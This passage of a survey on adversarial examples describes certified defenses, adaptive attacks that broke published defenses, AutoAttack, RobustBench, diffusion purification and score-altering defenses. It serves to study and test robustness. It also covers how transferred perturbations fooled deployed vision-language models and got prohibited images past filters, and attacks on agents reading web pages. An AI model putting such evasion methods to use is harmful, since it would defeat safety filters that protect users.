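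The defender has to estimate p₁ from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence. If σ is 0.5, all the noisy copies get the same label and the defender wants 99.9% confidence, 1,000 copies would give a radius of 1.23 and 100,000 copies would give 1.91. Large radii therefore require many runs of the network for each image, although the runs can be done in parallel.

Increasing the noise does not always increase the radius. Doubling σ to 1 would double the radius if p₁ stayed the same, but noisier images are harder to classify. If p₁ fell from 99% to 85%, the radius would shrink from 1.16 to 1.04.

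### Proofs that follow intervals through the network

Interval bound propagation can certify a prediction without sampling. It represents each pixel by the range of values an attacker could give it, then computes the resulting range for every neuron, layer by layer. If the lowest possible logit of the predicted class is above the highest possible logit of every other class, no allowed perturbation can change the label.

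The ranges are often wider than necessary. Suppose two neurons both copy a pixel that can lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next neuron subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but the method treats the two neurons as independent and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors build up over many layers, so a network has to be trained to keep its ranges narrow. Cullen and colleagues note that these methods limit the choice of architecture and need too much time and memory for complex networks.

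Only one entry on the CIFAR-10 RobustBench list, a five-layer network from 2020, has a provable accuracy figure. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, its provable accuracy is 32.24% and its measured accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so better attacks could lower the measured figure by at most 0.4 points. But it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, about half as many as the best adversarially trained networks. At the easier limit of 4/255, the certified classifier in Tramèr's comparison with detectors had a provable accuracy of 39%.

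### What a certificate covers

A certificate guarantees that the label stays the same within the radius, not that the label is correct. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a useless classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same class a probability of 75%, which would get a certificate for every image. An adversarial example can also get a certificate if it lies far enough inside the wrong class.

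Researchers avoid this problem in their tests by counting only images that the model also classifies correctly. A company using the model cannot do this because it does not know the correct labels. If an attacker altered an image before the model received it, the certificate shows only that further small changes would not alter the answer. For a clean image that the model classifies correctly, the guarantee rules out in advance every attack within the radius.

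The radius is also specific to one norm. An L2 radius of 1.16 covers changes of about 5 brightness levels in every color value of a CIFAR-10 image. A 224 by 224 pixel photograph has 49 times as many values, so the same radius doesn't cover a change of even one level in every value. Cullen and colleagues point out that certified radii are often too small to rule out perturbations that people wouldn't notice, and that the usual certificates are unlikely to cover rotations or shifts of the image.

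They also warn that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to search. If an image has a certified radius of 1.16, every attempt within that distance will fail, so the attacker can start further out. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. The proof holds whatever the attacker knows, but hiding the certificates makes adversarial examples outside the radius harder to find.

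Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the objection that a partial guarantee is still better than none, but reply that users who hear the word "guarantee" may neglect other protections. They criticize how people interpret and use certificates and do not dispute the mathematics.

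## Thirteen defenses already tested against adaptive attacks

After the failures at ICLR 2018, researchers came to expect anyone proposing a defense to first try to break it with an adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues called such attacks the de facto standard and broke thirteen recent defenses from three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Most of the designers had run their own adaptive attacks, but these were too weak. The group chose the thirteen as teaching examples, so the result doesn't show what share of all defenses from those years would fail.

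### The 2019 checklist

Advice on how to run such tests already existed. Carlini and colleagues had published a checklist in February 2019. The nine authors included people who had designed defenses, such as Papernot and Mądry, and people who had broken them, such as Carlini and Athalye. They asked designers to change sides once they had finished a defense, and to try as hard as possible to show that it did not work. Their main recommendations were:

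- State a threat model precise enough for an experiment to refute the claim. Attackers must then keep to it. If a defense claims to withstand L2 perturbations of up to 1.5, an adversarial example outside that limit does not break it.
- Attack the complete defense, with a loss that suits it.
- Use attacks that differ from one another. At least one should work without gradients, one should see only labels, and one should transfer from a similar model. Iterative FGSM and PGD are so alike that running both adds little.
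- Let each attack run until it stops improving. Doubling the number of steps should not produce more adversarial examples.
- Count successes image by image, across all the attacks.
- Publish the code and the trained model. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR 2018 defenses as they spent testing them.

Counting image by image matters because attacks may succeed on different images. If one attack fools a model on 50% of the images and another fools it on a different 40%, robust accuracy is at most 10%, although neither attack alone brings it below 50%.

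Some of the recommendations are ways to test the attack rather than the defense. The designer of a randomized defense can fix the random choices to a single value and attack again. If the attack still fails, randomness cannot be the reason, and the attack probably contains a mistake. A new attack should also succeed against a defense already known to be broken.

The first item on the list is a warning not to follow the list mindlessly. Carlini and colleagues pointed out that an ineffective defense could pass every item, and that adversarial training with PGD, one of the strongest defenses, does not pass them all.

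A later version of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) shows how easily answers to the checklist become a formality. It describes a form of adversarial training in which a second network learns to produce the perturbations, and its appendix answers the checklist point by point. The entry on the threat model mentions that the defense has no detector, denoiser or masked gradients, but a threat model should describe the attacker. The entry on adaptive attacks lists two standard attacks, PGD and Carlini–Wagner, and one designed for this model. The tests themselves were fairly broad and included transferred images and random search.

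### An activation function that misleads gradients

One of the thirteen defenses, k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA), masks gradients on purpose. Each layer passes on only its k largest activations and sets the rest to zero, whereas a layer in an ordinary network passes on all its positive activations. Suppose a layer has activations of 3.0, 2.1, 2.0 and 0.4, and k is 2. The next layer receives the first two. If a tiny change to the image raises the third activation to 2.2, the next layer receives the first and third instead, and the second is set to zero. With many such switches in every layer, the output jumps often as the image changes. A gradient describes the slope only up to the next jump, which may be very close.

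The designers tested k-WTA on CIFAR-10 with standard gradient attacks. Under these attacks, networks using k-WTA had 13.1% accuracy with ordinary training and 50.0% with adversarial training. But the defense had made the gradients useless, so the tests mostly measured how well k-WTA disrupted gradients.

Tramèr and colleagues instead estimated the slope from the loss at many random points around the image. A single jump hardly affects an average over many points, so the estimate shows the broader trend that the exact gradient misses. Uesato and colleagues had used the same principle in 2018. Accuracy fell to 0% for the first network and 0.16% for the second under the attack by Tramèr and colleagues.

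The second figure is striking because adversarial training with PGD keeps about 44% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without k-WTA. Adding k-WTA therefore destroyed the robustness that adversarial training should have provided, probably because the attack used during training followed the same misleading gradients and so produced weak examples for the network to train on. Thermometer encoding had weakened adversarial training in a similar way.

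### Networks trained to disagree

Another of the thirteen defenses, by Pang and colleagues, averages the predictions of several networks. A penalty during training pushes the networks to differ in how they divide probability among the wrong classes. Given a picture of a cat, one network might assign 90% to cat and most of the rest to dog, while another assigns most of the rest to truck. An image that pushes the first network toward dog should then have less effect on the second.

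The designers reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a ten-step PGD attack with an L∞ limit of 0.01. According to Carlini and colleagues, direct attacks on CIFAR-10 generally need up to 100 or even 1,000 steps to converge at a limit of 8/255, and they saw few realistic situations in which an attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000. Tramèr and colleagues tuned the attack properly and ran it for more steps, which reduced accuracy to 0%.

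A simple attack broke this defense. Its designers had reported 30.4% accuracy under attack at a perturbation limit of 0.02. At the same limit, Croce and Hein reduced accuracy to 0.18% with a single 100-step run using the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

### Simpler attacks on detectors

Two of the thirteen defenses detect adversarial images by adding random noise to an image and observing how the network's output changes. Noise tends to move an adversarial image's logits back toward the correct class, and the first detector, by Roth and colleagues, flags images that show this pattern. They had tested it against attacks that took the noise into account.

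Tramèr and colleagues chose a natural image from another class and looked for a perturbation that gave the attacked image almost the same logits. This single objective aimed to both change the label and evade the detector, so they left the detector's formula out of their loss. Success was not certain, because two images with equal logits could still react differently to noise, but the detector accepted most of the resulting images.

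The second detector, by Hu and colleagues, tests for two properties of natural images. A natural image usually keeps its label under noise, but a short attack can change that label. The designers expected every adversarial image to fail one of the tests, because noise changes the labels of images near the decision boundary, and an attack needs many steps to change the labels of images far from it. The designers' own adaptive attack minimized a weighted sum of four losses.

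Suitable weights are even harder to find for four terms than for the two-part sums used against other detectors. If the attack fails, the designer can't tell whether the defense or the choice of weights is responsible. Tramèr and colleagues evaded the detector with a simpler attack and made simplicity their first rule for adaptive attacks.

A simple attack must still account for every part of the defense. One of the thirteen defenses protects speech recognizers by transcribing the beginning of a recording separately and comparing the result with the beginning of the full transcript. In an adversarial recording, the two often differ. The designers had tried attacking two parts of the recording separately and joining them. This often fails because a recognizer uses context, so joining the parts changes how each is transcribed. Searching for one perturbation that produces the desired text in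 both the separate and full transcripts avoids this problem.

Many of the designers' losses were also what Tramèr and colleagues call inconsistent. A loss is consistent if a better value always means the attack is closer to success. If an attack can improve its loss without getting closer to fooling the defense, extra steps and restarts are wasted. Designers often made this mistake when they copied a loss, or a technique such as BPDA or EOT, from an earlier paper without checking whether it suited the new defense.

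### The four parts of AutoAttack

Croce and Hein approached the same problem from the other side. They had found that even papers that tried to follow the 2019 checklist could test their defenses badly. They blamed the lack of a procedure that works without tuning. In March 2020, a month after the study of the thirteen defenses, they released AutoAttack, which combines four attacks with fixed settings:

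1. Auto-PGD (APGD) with the cross-entropy loss, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.
2. APGD with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
3. FAB, which treats the boundary between two classes as flat near the current image and looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses it.
4. Square Attack, which changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help. It sees only the model's scores and makes up to 5,000 queries.

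Each of the first three takes 100 steps per run. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, but the best size differs between models. APGD starts with steps of twice the perturbation limit, which lets it explore the whole allowed region. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after 22, 41, 57 and 70 steps, and so on at shrinking intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far. It does the same if the step size did not change at the last check and the best loss has not improved since then.

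### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

The second attack uses the loss that Croce and Hein proposed for saturated networks, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). In its basic form, it is

DLR = −(z_y − highest other logit) / (z₁ − z₃)

where z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₁ and z₃ are the largest and third-largest logits. The attack tries to raise this value, which becomes positive when the label is wrong. For logits of 5, 2 and 1, with the first class correct, it is −3/4. If training stretches the logits to 500, 200 and 100, it is −300/400, which is the same. Adding 10 to every logit changes nothing either, because the additions cancel.

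This loss never uses the softmax and has the same gradient for stretched and unstretched logits, so the saturation that made defensive distillation look strong doesn't affect it. The Carlini–Wagner loss also avoids the softmax, but its size still grows with the logits, so extreme scaling could in principle cause trouble.

Tramèr and colleagues noted that one of the thirteen defenses had the same weakness as distillation. This defense, from another paper by Pang and colleagues, gives each class a fixed center and trains the network to place images near the center of their class. The scores are based on squared distances to these widely spaced centers, so they differ a lot and easily saturate a softmax. Without an attack, the network classified 93.52% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. APGD with cross-entropy lowered this only to 89.48%, but APGD with the DLR loss lowered it to 0.00%.

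The choice of loss mattered more than the step size. Over 43 models with L∞ defenses, the best version of ordinary PGD left an average accuracy of 54.84% and APGD left 54.00%, both with cross-entropy. Changing APGD's loss to DLR lowered the average to 48.53%. Changing it to the Carlini–Wagner loss lowered the average to 49.46%, so most of the gain came from dropping cross-entropy. DLR fails less badly than the Carlini–Wagner loss, which was up to 21 points worse on individual models and never more than 5 points better.

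### Testing about 50 models again

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. For 48 of the 49 models without randomness, they measured lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported. The gap was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8. For the other model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the original, which came from an attack that used 180 restarts and far more computation. An MNIST defense had the largest drop, from 64.25% to zero.

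They also tested nine randomized models. For three, they averaged each gradient over 20 random draws. The other six came from a single paper, and randomness affected them so little that the group attacked them without averaging. All nine did worse than reported, seven of them by more than 10 points. One of the nine was ME-Net, also among the thirteen defenses. It hides random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. The attack reduced the accuracy of its adversarially trained version from a reported 52.8% to 26.3%.

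The table shows why one attack is not enough to test a defense. All figures are percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the L∞ limits differ between rows.

| Defense | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class centers (8/255) | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Diverse ensemble (0.02) | 93.44 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 88.55 | 0.00 | 30.4 |
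| k-WTA with adversarial training (0.031) | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| Bilateral adversarial training (8/255) | 92.82 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 | 66.9 |

The gradient attacks broke the ensemble almost completely, but Square Attack hardly affected it. Against k-WTA, Square Attack did better than the gradient attacks, and FAB found no adversarial examples. In the last row, APGD with the DLR loss and FAB each come within three points of the combined result, but neither reaches it, because the attacks succeed on partly different images.

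At least four of the thirteen defenses (the three in the upper rows and ME-Net) appear in both studies. AutoAttack showed that all four were much weaker than reported, although nobody had adapted it to them. Their designers would have discovered this before publication if they had run a standard test of this kind.

### RobustBench

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built the *RobustBench* leaderboard around AutoAttack so that every model faces the same test. They run the test themselves instead of relying on the designers' figures, and they offer most of the models for download so that others can attack them. By the paper's later version, the site had results for more than 120 models. In 2026, Bunzel still described it as the most widely used standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness.

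RobustBench accepts only models that AutoAttack is likely to evaluate reliably. A model must generally have nonzero gradients, give the same output every time for the same image, and not run an optimization loop when it classifies. The rules exclude thermometer encoding, random resizing and Defense-GAN, and correspond closely to the three kinds of obfuscated gradients found in 2018. Croce and colleagues argue that defenses of these kinds often make attacks harder without making the model much more robust. They acknowledge that randomness can be useful, as in certified defenses, and that the rules may bias the leaderboard.

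The leaderboard also has a column for the best known attack on each model. Anyone can submit a stronger result, and the leaderboard then uses the lower accuracy. AutoAttack prints a warning if the black-box Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below the gradient attacks' result, since this is a known sign of masked gradients.

Croce and colleagues added this warning because of k-WTA, whose network satisfies all three rules. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 18.50%, but fell to 7.40% when the group ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one. The tailored attack by Tramèr and colleagues had reduced the accuracy of a k-WTA network with a similar reported accuracy to 0.16%. AutoAttack correctly showed that the defense was weak, but someone using its result to compare defenses would still have overestimated k-WTA's robustness.

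### The limit of a fixed set of attacks

AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every defense, so it is not adaptive. It cannot add a detector's score to the loss, replace a filter on the backward pass or account for a defense that compares two transcripts. Designers also know the four attacks in advance. They may, even unintentionally, keep the changes that make AutoAttack fail and drop those that don't, which makes a high score weaker evidence of robustness to other attacks. Croce and colleagues invite outside attacks partly to prevent this.

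Croce and Hein described AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses, not the ultimate attack. When it fails to break a defense, the designers still have to look for an attack suited to that defense. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses and concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

Researchers testing language models later repeated the mistake of running old attacks unchanged, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

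## Later defenses based on purification, ensembles and altered scores

By the end of 2020, researchers could test a new defense with a checklist, a standard set of attacks and a public leaderboard. New defenses kept failing anyway, some more badly than others. Some of the evaluation errors were also new, because the latest defenses run long random computations for which an attacker can easily compute the wrong gradients.

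### Cleaning images with a diffusion model

Defense-GAN and PixelDefend had cleaned images with a generative model before classifying them. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, tried this with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into pictures by removing a little of the noise at a time. Their defense, DiffPure, first adds random noise to the image x:

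x(t) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise

The closer α is to 1, the less noise the image receives. The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. On CIFAR-10, with the usual noise schedule, α is about 0.9 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1. A perturbation of 8/255 is about 0.06 on that scale, so the noise should mask it.

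Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and adversarial images move closer together as the noise increases. But too much noise erases what the picture shows, so they had to choose an intermediate amount. The theorem doesn't establish how close the two distributions are at that noise level, and the remaining difference may still be enough to change the predicted label.

DiffPure works with an existing classifier and isn't tied to one norm. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70.64% under AutoAttack at an L∞ limit of 8/255, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network of the same size that used no extra data. The evaluation used 512 images, with the attack's gradients averaged over 20 random draws (EOT).

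### Why the gradient is expensive and easily wrong

An attacker with full access has to differentiate through the whole denoising process, which on CIFAR-10 runs the diffusion network about 100 times. Ordinary backpropagation stores the network's internal values for every run. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) gives an example in which five denoising steps with a 2 GB model used up to 25 GB of memory. At that rate, 100 steps would need about 500 GB.

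Nie and colleagues avoided this with the adjoint method, which stores almost nothing. It solves a second equation for the gradient while retracing the denoising process backward. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) notes that this gradient is exact in theory, but in practice depends on the numerical solver's accuracy. If the retraced images differ from those produced during denoising, the attack computes its gradient at the wrong images. *NADD* (2026) warns that the adjoint method can overstate robust accuracy.

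Others attacked a shortened version of the defense. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) calls exact gradients for DiffPure impossible to calculate and uses denoising steps five times as long, which reduces the number of network runs from 100 to 20. BPDA, which replaces the purifier on the backward pass, takes even less compute but is a much weaker attack here. It left DiffPure's accuracy at 81.40%, almost 11 points above the result with adjoint gradients.

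Exact gradients turned out to be affordable. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, used checkpointing, a standard way to save memory by repeating part of the computation:

1. Run the full denoising process, saving only the image and the random noise at each step.
2. Reload the image from before the last step, run that step again, and compute the gradient through it.
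3. Discard the network's internal values and do the same for the step before, until the gradient reaches the attacker's image.

For a CIFAR-10 image, 100 saved images and their noise take up about 2.5 MB. The attack has to run every denoising step twice, but it doesn't approximate anything.

### Counting successes against a random defense

The label DiffPure gives an image can change from one run to the next, which makes it hard to tell whether an attack has succeeded. If the defense misclassifies an image in 10% of runs, an attacker who checks the label once after each of 20 steps has an 88% chance of seeing at least one mistake. Counting that mistake as a successful attack exaggerates how well the attack works. Du and colleagues instead purified the finished adversarial image 50 times and averaged the classifier's outputs.

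This correction matters for *DiffAttack* (2023), an earlier attack that also recomputed the denoising process in segments but added a loss on the intermediate images. Its reported result was almost as low as the later one, but most of the gain disappeared when Du and colleagues tested it with 50 purifications. The table shows DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
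| BPDA with EOT (2022) | 81.40% |
| AutoAttack with adjoint gradients (2022) | 70.64% |
| *DiffAttack*, as first reported | 46.88% |
| *DiffAttack*, 50 purifications per image | 61.57% |
| Exact gradients, one purification | 45.69% |
| Exact gradients, 50 purifications per image | 42.75% |

On a version of the defense that uses a different type of diffusion model, exact gradients lowered accuracy to 35.29%.

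When Nie and colleagues removed the randomness from the denoising steps in the original paper, accuracy under attack was only 39.86%, and they suggested that randomness made the defense more robust. But the later figure of 42.75% for the random version suggests that randomness had mostly made the attack harder to carry out. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) also describes an earlier re-evaluation that found that the robustness of diffusion models had been overestimated.

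DiffPure, however, kept an accuracy of 42.75%, close to the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. With 50 purifications, it classifies 93.33% of unaltered images correctly. A better attack may still lower the 42.75%.

### Newer purifiers

Some later purifiers clean an image by running an optimization on it, which gives attackers another way to get the gradient wrong. *TARO* (2026) describes one such purifier and explains that an attack on it needs second derivatives, because each cleaning step follows a gradient that changes when the attacker changes the image. An attack that treats this inner gradient as a constant will still run, but the gradient it computes for the image will be incomplete. The paper's tests include an attack that differentiates through the complete optimization.

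*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (November 2026) tests purifiers on web pages that AI agents read as images. Its attack computes exact gradients through every denoising step and averages over the random noise. To check whether the attack had converged, the researchers continued it to 180 steps on 20 shopping pages. Accuracy fell by another 2.5 points with one purifier and another 15 with a second, though with so few pages the second drop could plausibly be anywhere from 2.5 to 30 points.

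The attack gained 15 points from extra steps, so it had not converged, and its earlier result overstated the second purifier's robustness. At a limit of 128/255, an attack can turn the whole page gray, yet the two purifiers still had accuracies of 30% and 35%. Unless an agent can guess correctly that often from a blank page, the attack is still missing adversarial examples.

### Sabre and the single line of code

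Sabre, presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024, had a mistake in its evaluation code. Alec Diallo and Paul Patras designed the defense to split an image into frequency components, filter out those likely to carry a perturbation, and rebuild the image from the rest. They reported that Sabre closed the gap between accuracy on normal images and accuracy under attack.

Nicholas Carlini responded to the Sabre defense in *Cutting through Buggy Adversarial Example Defenses* (2024). He saw signs of masked gradients in the published results and traced them to a bug in the evaluation code. Correcting one line reduced Sabre's robust accuracy to 0%.

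Diallo and Patras then added a component that the original paper had not described. Carlini found a second bug in the new code, and changing one more line lowered robust accuracy below the baseline's. After he posted these results, Diallo and Patras changed the defense again. This time he disabled one line during the attack, and robust accuracy returned to 0%.

The attack required no new technique. The bug was in the code rather than in the method the paper described, so no one could have found it from the paper alone. This supports the 2019 advice to publish code. Without the code, Carlini would have had to rebuild the defense and might never have learned why the original tests failed.

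### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

In *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed a defense that gives the network several copies of each image at different resolutions, with random noise and small shifts. They also trained a separate classifier on each of several inner layers, because an attack on the final layer often doesn't change the predictions from earlier layers.

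A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions. It adjusts the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate, then takes the median score for each class. An attacker therefore gains little by pushing one layer to an extreme score.

Without adversarial training, their best models reached about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255. The CIFAR-100 accuracy exceeded the best result on RobustBench. The attacks also produced perturbations that resembled the target class, which seemed to show that the network relied on the same features people do.

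Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Carlini and Florian Tramèr replied the same year in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*. They found that both the randomness and the method of combining predictions masked the gradients. Taking a median, for example, can have this effect. If three layers give a class scores of 1, 4 and 9, the median is 4, and small changes to the 1 or the 9 don't affect it. The gradient therefore passes through only one layer, and its direction changes when random noise changes which layer that is.

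Standard adaptive attacks reduced accuracy from 62% to below 15% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to below 15% on CIFAR-100. Perturbations that look meaningful to people are therefore not good evidence of robustness. They show that the gradient contains some recognizable structure, but an attacker may still find a smaller or less recognizable change that works.

### Misleading attackers who see only scores

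Other designers gave up on stopping attackers with full access and tried to protect models that attackers can only query. The Square Attack from AutoAttack tries random changes to an image and keeps each one only if it lowers the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. The attack succeeds when the margin drops below zero. Within 2,500 queries, it lowers an undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 0.09%.

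Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, proposed a defense, AAA, that alters the scores after the network has computed them. It divides the possible margins into intervals of length 6 and reverses the order within each one. In the interval from 0 to 6, the version called AAA-linear shows roughly 6 minus the true margin:

| True margin | Margin the attacker sees |
|---|---|
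| 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 |

A change that lowers the true margin from 5 to 4 appears to raise it from 1 to 2, so the attack rejects it. The defense rarely changes the predicted label, and it adjusts the confidence scores to better match the model's accuracy. On CIFAR-10, AAA-linear kept 80.59% accuracy under the Square Attack at 8/255, compared with 67.44% for an adversarially trained network.

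An attacker who knows about the reversal can look for changes that raise the margin. When Chen and colleagues tested this, accuracy after 100 queries fell from 81.36% to 57.31%. They therefore proposed a second version, AAA-sine, in which the displayed margin rises and falls in a wave. The same attack lowered its accuracy only from 78.34% to 76.41%. However, 100 queries is a small budget, and an attacker who always searches in one direction will get stuck where the wave turns.

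The AAA paper also argued that real attackers would not know which defense they faced. Kerckhoffs' principle rules out relying on that ignorance, and the paper stated that AAA does not improve robustness against attackers with full access.

### Changing direction

*Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, February 2026) broke AAA with a small change to the Square Attack. The modified attack tries to lower the displayed margin until a set number of attempts in a row have failed, then tries to raise it, switching direction whenever it gets stuck. This works because each stretch of AAA's wave that misleads an attacker moving in one direction helps one moving in the other.

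They replaced AAA with their own defense, in which the displayed margin jumps between two branches that alternate in narrow bands. As the true margin falls, the displayed margin falls on the upper branch and rises on the lower one. With their settings, a true margin of 3.0 appears as 3.9 and a true margin of 2.8 appears as 0.96. An attacker trying to lower the margin accepts the image whose true margin is 2.8 and is then trapped unless it jumps straight to a wrong label, because every smaller positive margin appears as more than 0.96.

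The table gives accuracy in percent for one ImageNet network, RegNet-Y, after 2,500 queries with an L∞ limit of 0.05. Fu and colleagues used only images the network originally classified correctly.

| Version of the Square Attack | No defense | AAA-linear | AAA-sine | Dashed Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.1 | 79.9 | 61.7 | 76.4 |
| Changing direction | 6.9 | 17.5 | 41.5 | 77.7 |
| Simulated annealing | 61.5 | 68.5 | 62.6 | 66.3 |

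Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a change that looks worse, but does so less often as the search goes on. It was the most successful of their attacks on the Dashed Line Defense, and they treated the resulting 66.3% as its worst-case accuracy. But the same attack reduced the undefended network's accuracy only to 61.5%, while the standard attack reduced it to 3.1%. Since simulated annealing did so poorly against an undefended network within its budget, the 66.3% may mostly reflect the attack's weakness rather than the defense's strength.

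*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) described nearly the same attack on AAA-sine in July and called it Pendulum. On CIFAR-10, changing direction after ten failures raised the Square Attack's success rate from 45.80% to 81.42%. Successful attacks took 2,946 queries on average instead of 115, so AAA-sine still slows an attacker down.

### Random scaling of the logits

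Dashtbani and colleagues also proposed a defense that multiplies all the logits by a new random number for every query, for example between 0.5 and 10. The label stays the same, but the margins from two queries are no longer comparable. The defense reduced the Square Attack's success rate on their CIFAR-10 network from 100% to 59.85%.

For their adaptive test, they averaged several queries at each step. When they limited the search to 1,000 steps, ten queries per step raised the success rate from 40.48% to 55.48%. But an attacker does not need to average, because they assume that the attacker sees the scaled logits. The loss that Croce and Hein designed for saturated networks does not depend on the scale of the logits, so the random factor cancels and a search using this loss should behave almost as if the defense were absent.

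### Gradient Confusion

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, October 2026) presents the newest defense of this kind. The defense uses the model's Jacobian to work out which direction an attacker would infer from the scores, then adjusts the probabilities so that this direction differs as much as possible from the true one. It keeps the top label and limits the total change in the probabilities to about 0.5. Computing the Jacobian adds roughly 15% to the running time.

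On CIFAR-10, the defense reduced the Square Attack's success rate from 99.38% to 30.71% with an L∞ limit of 0.05 and at most 1,000 queries per image. Javeri and colleagues also tried two adaptive attacks on an ImageNet network, ViT-B/16. EOT succeeded 24.04% of the time and Pendulum 30.12%, which they reported as the worst case. Pendulum had succeeded 40.53% of the time against AAA.

These tests are weaker than they look. Both adaptive attacks did worse than the ordinary Square Attack, which ignores the defense and succeeded 33.83% of the time against the same defense and network. Gradient Confusion involves no randomness, so EOT only wastes queries by averaging ten identical outputs. Pendulum was designed to attack AAA, and its successful attacks in July had needed almost three times the 1,000 queries allowed here.

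The measured effect on the direction is also modest. Along the path of an attack on CIFAR-10, the inferred direction differed from the true one by an average of 25 to 28 degrees. A small step at 28 degrees to the best direction still makes 88% of the possible progress. The group's own theorem guarantees only that, at an angle of that size, a search using very small steps will misjudge about one change in six. An attacker could probably make up for this with more queries.

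Nobody appears to have published an independent attack on Gradient Confusion. One of its designers, AmirMahdi Sadeghzadeh, also helped to create Pendulum, so even the adaptive test was not fully independent. All these defenses leave the top label unchanged, so they do not protect against attacks that use only labels, such as the Boundary Attack, though these attacks need more queries.

### Images that mislead deployed models

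Many products return text instead of scores, and an attacker may not need to query them to make an adversarial image. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested six commercial and openly available models that answer questions about pictures. They made their perturbations on public image-recognition networks, without access to the target models' parameters, and relied on the perturbations transferring to those models.

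Zhang and colleagues ran hundreds of attacks that tried either to disguise who was in a picture or to get prohibited images past filters. Success rates ranged from 22% to 100%, depending on the model and the task. They deliberately used methods known for about a decade, so a more sophisticated attacker could probably do better. The models followed their rules but misperceived the pictures, so training a model to refuse harmful requests does not fix the problem.

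## Breaking image-classifier defenses automatically

Breaking a published defense usually takes an expert a few hours and rarely requires a new idea. If software could do this work, designers could test a defense properly before publishing it. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defense requires its own tuning. Researchers have since automated much of the tuning, and language models can now write the attack code.

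### Searching through known components

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, started from the observation that most adaptive attacks combine the same few parts. Their tool, A³, searches for a good combination of three things:

- The attack algorithm and its settings, such as the number of steps.
- Changes that make the network easier to attack. The tool can remove a layer, or use BPDA to replace it on the backward pass.
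- The loss, including whether it uses logits or probabilities and whether the attack is targeted.

A³ makes its adversarial images on the altered network but counts only those that also fool the original. It first uses one standard attack to test each possible removal and replacement. It then tests 64 attacks on 100 images, the best 16 on 200 images and the best 4 on 400, and keeps the best one. It repeats this search on the images that are still classified correctly until it has a sequence of three attacks.

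Such a search can replace choosing a stand-in for BPDA by hand. Athalye and colleagues had worked out a formula by hand for thermometer encoding. A standard attack reduced a network with this defense to 18.5% accuracy when the stand-in was the identity function, and to 3.7% when it was a small trained network.

Yao and colleagues also tested A³ on defensive distillation. After searching for 84 minutes on one graphics card, A³ reduced a distilled CIFAR-10 network to 2.71% accuracy at an L∞ limit of 4/255. AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks, did almost as well (2.85%), probably because it already includes a loss for saturated networks.

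On 10 of the 24 models in the study, A³ lowered accuracy by 3.0 to 50.8 percentage points more than AutoAttack did. On five adversarially trained models from RobustBench, the two results differed by less than 0.1 points. The table compares A³ with attacks that experts had designed for three other defenses. Yao and colleagues ran AutoAttack themselves, so their figures for it can differ from earlier ones.

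| Defense | AutoAttack | A³ | Expert's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector that rejects low-confidence images | 77.64% | 26.87% | 31.6% |
| k-WTA with adversarial training | 5.40% | 2.31% | 0.16% |
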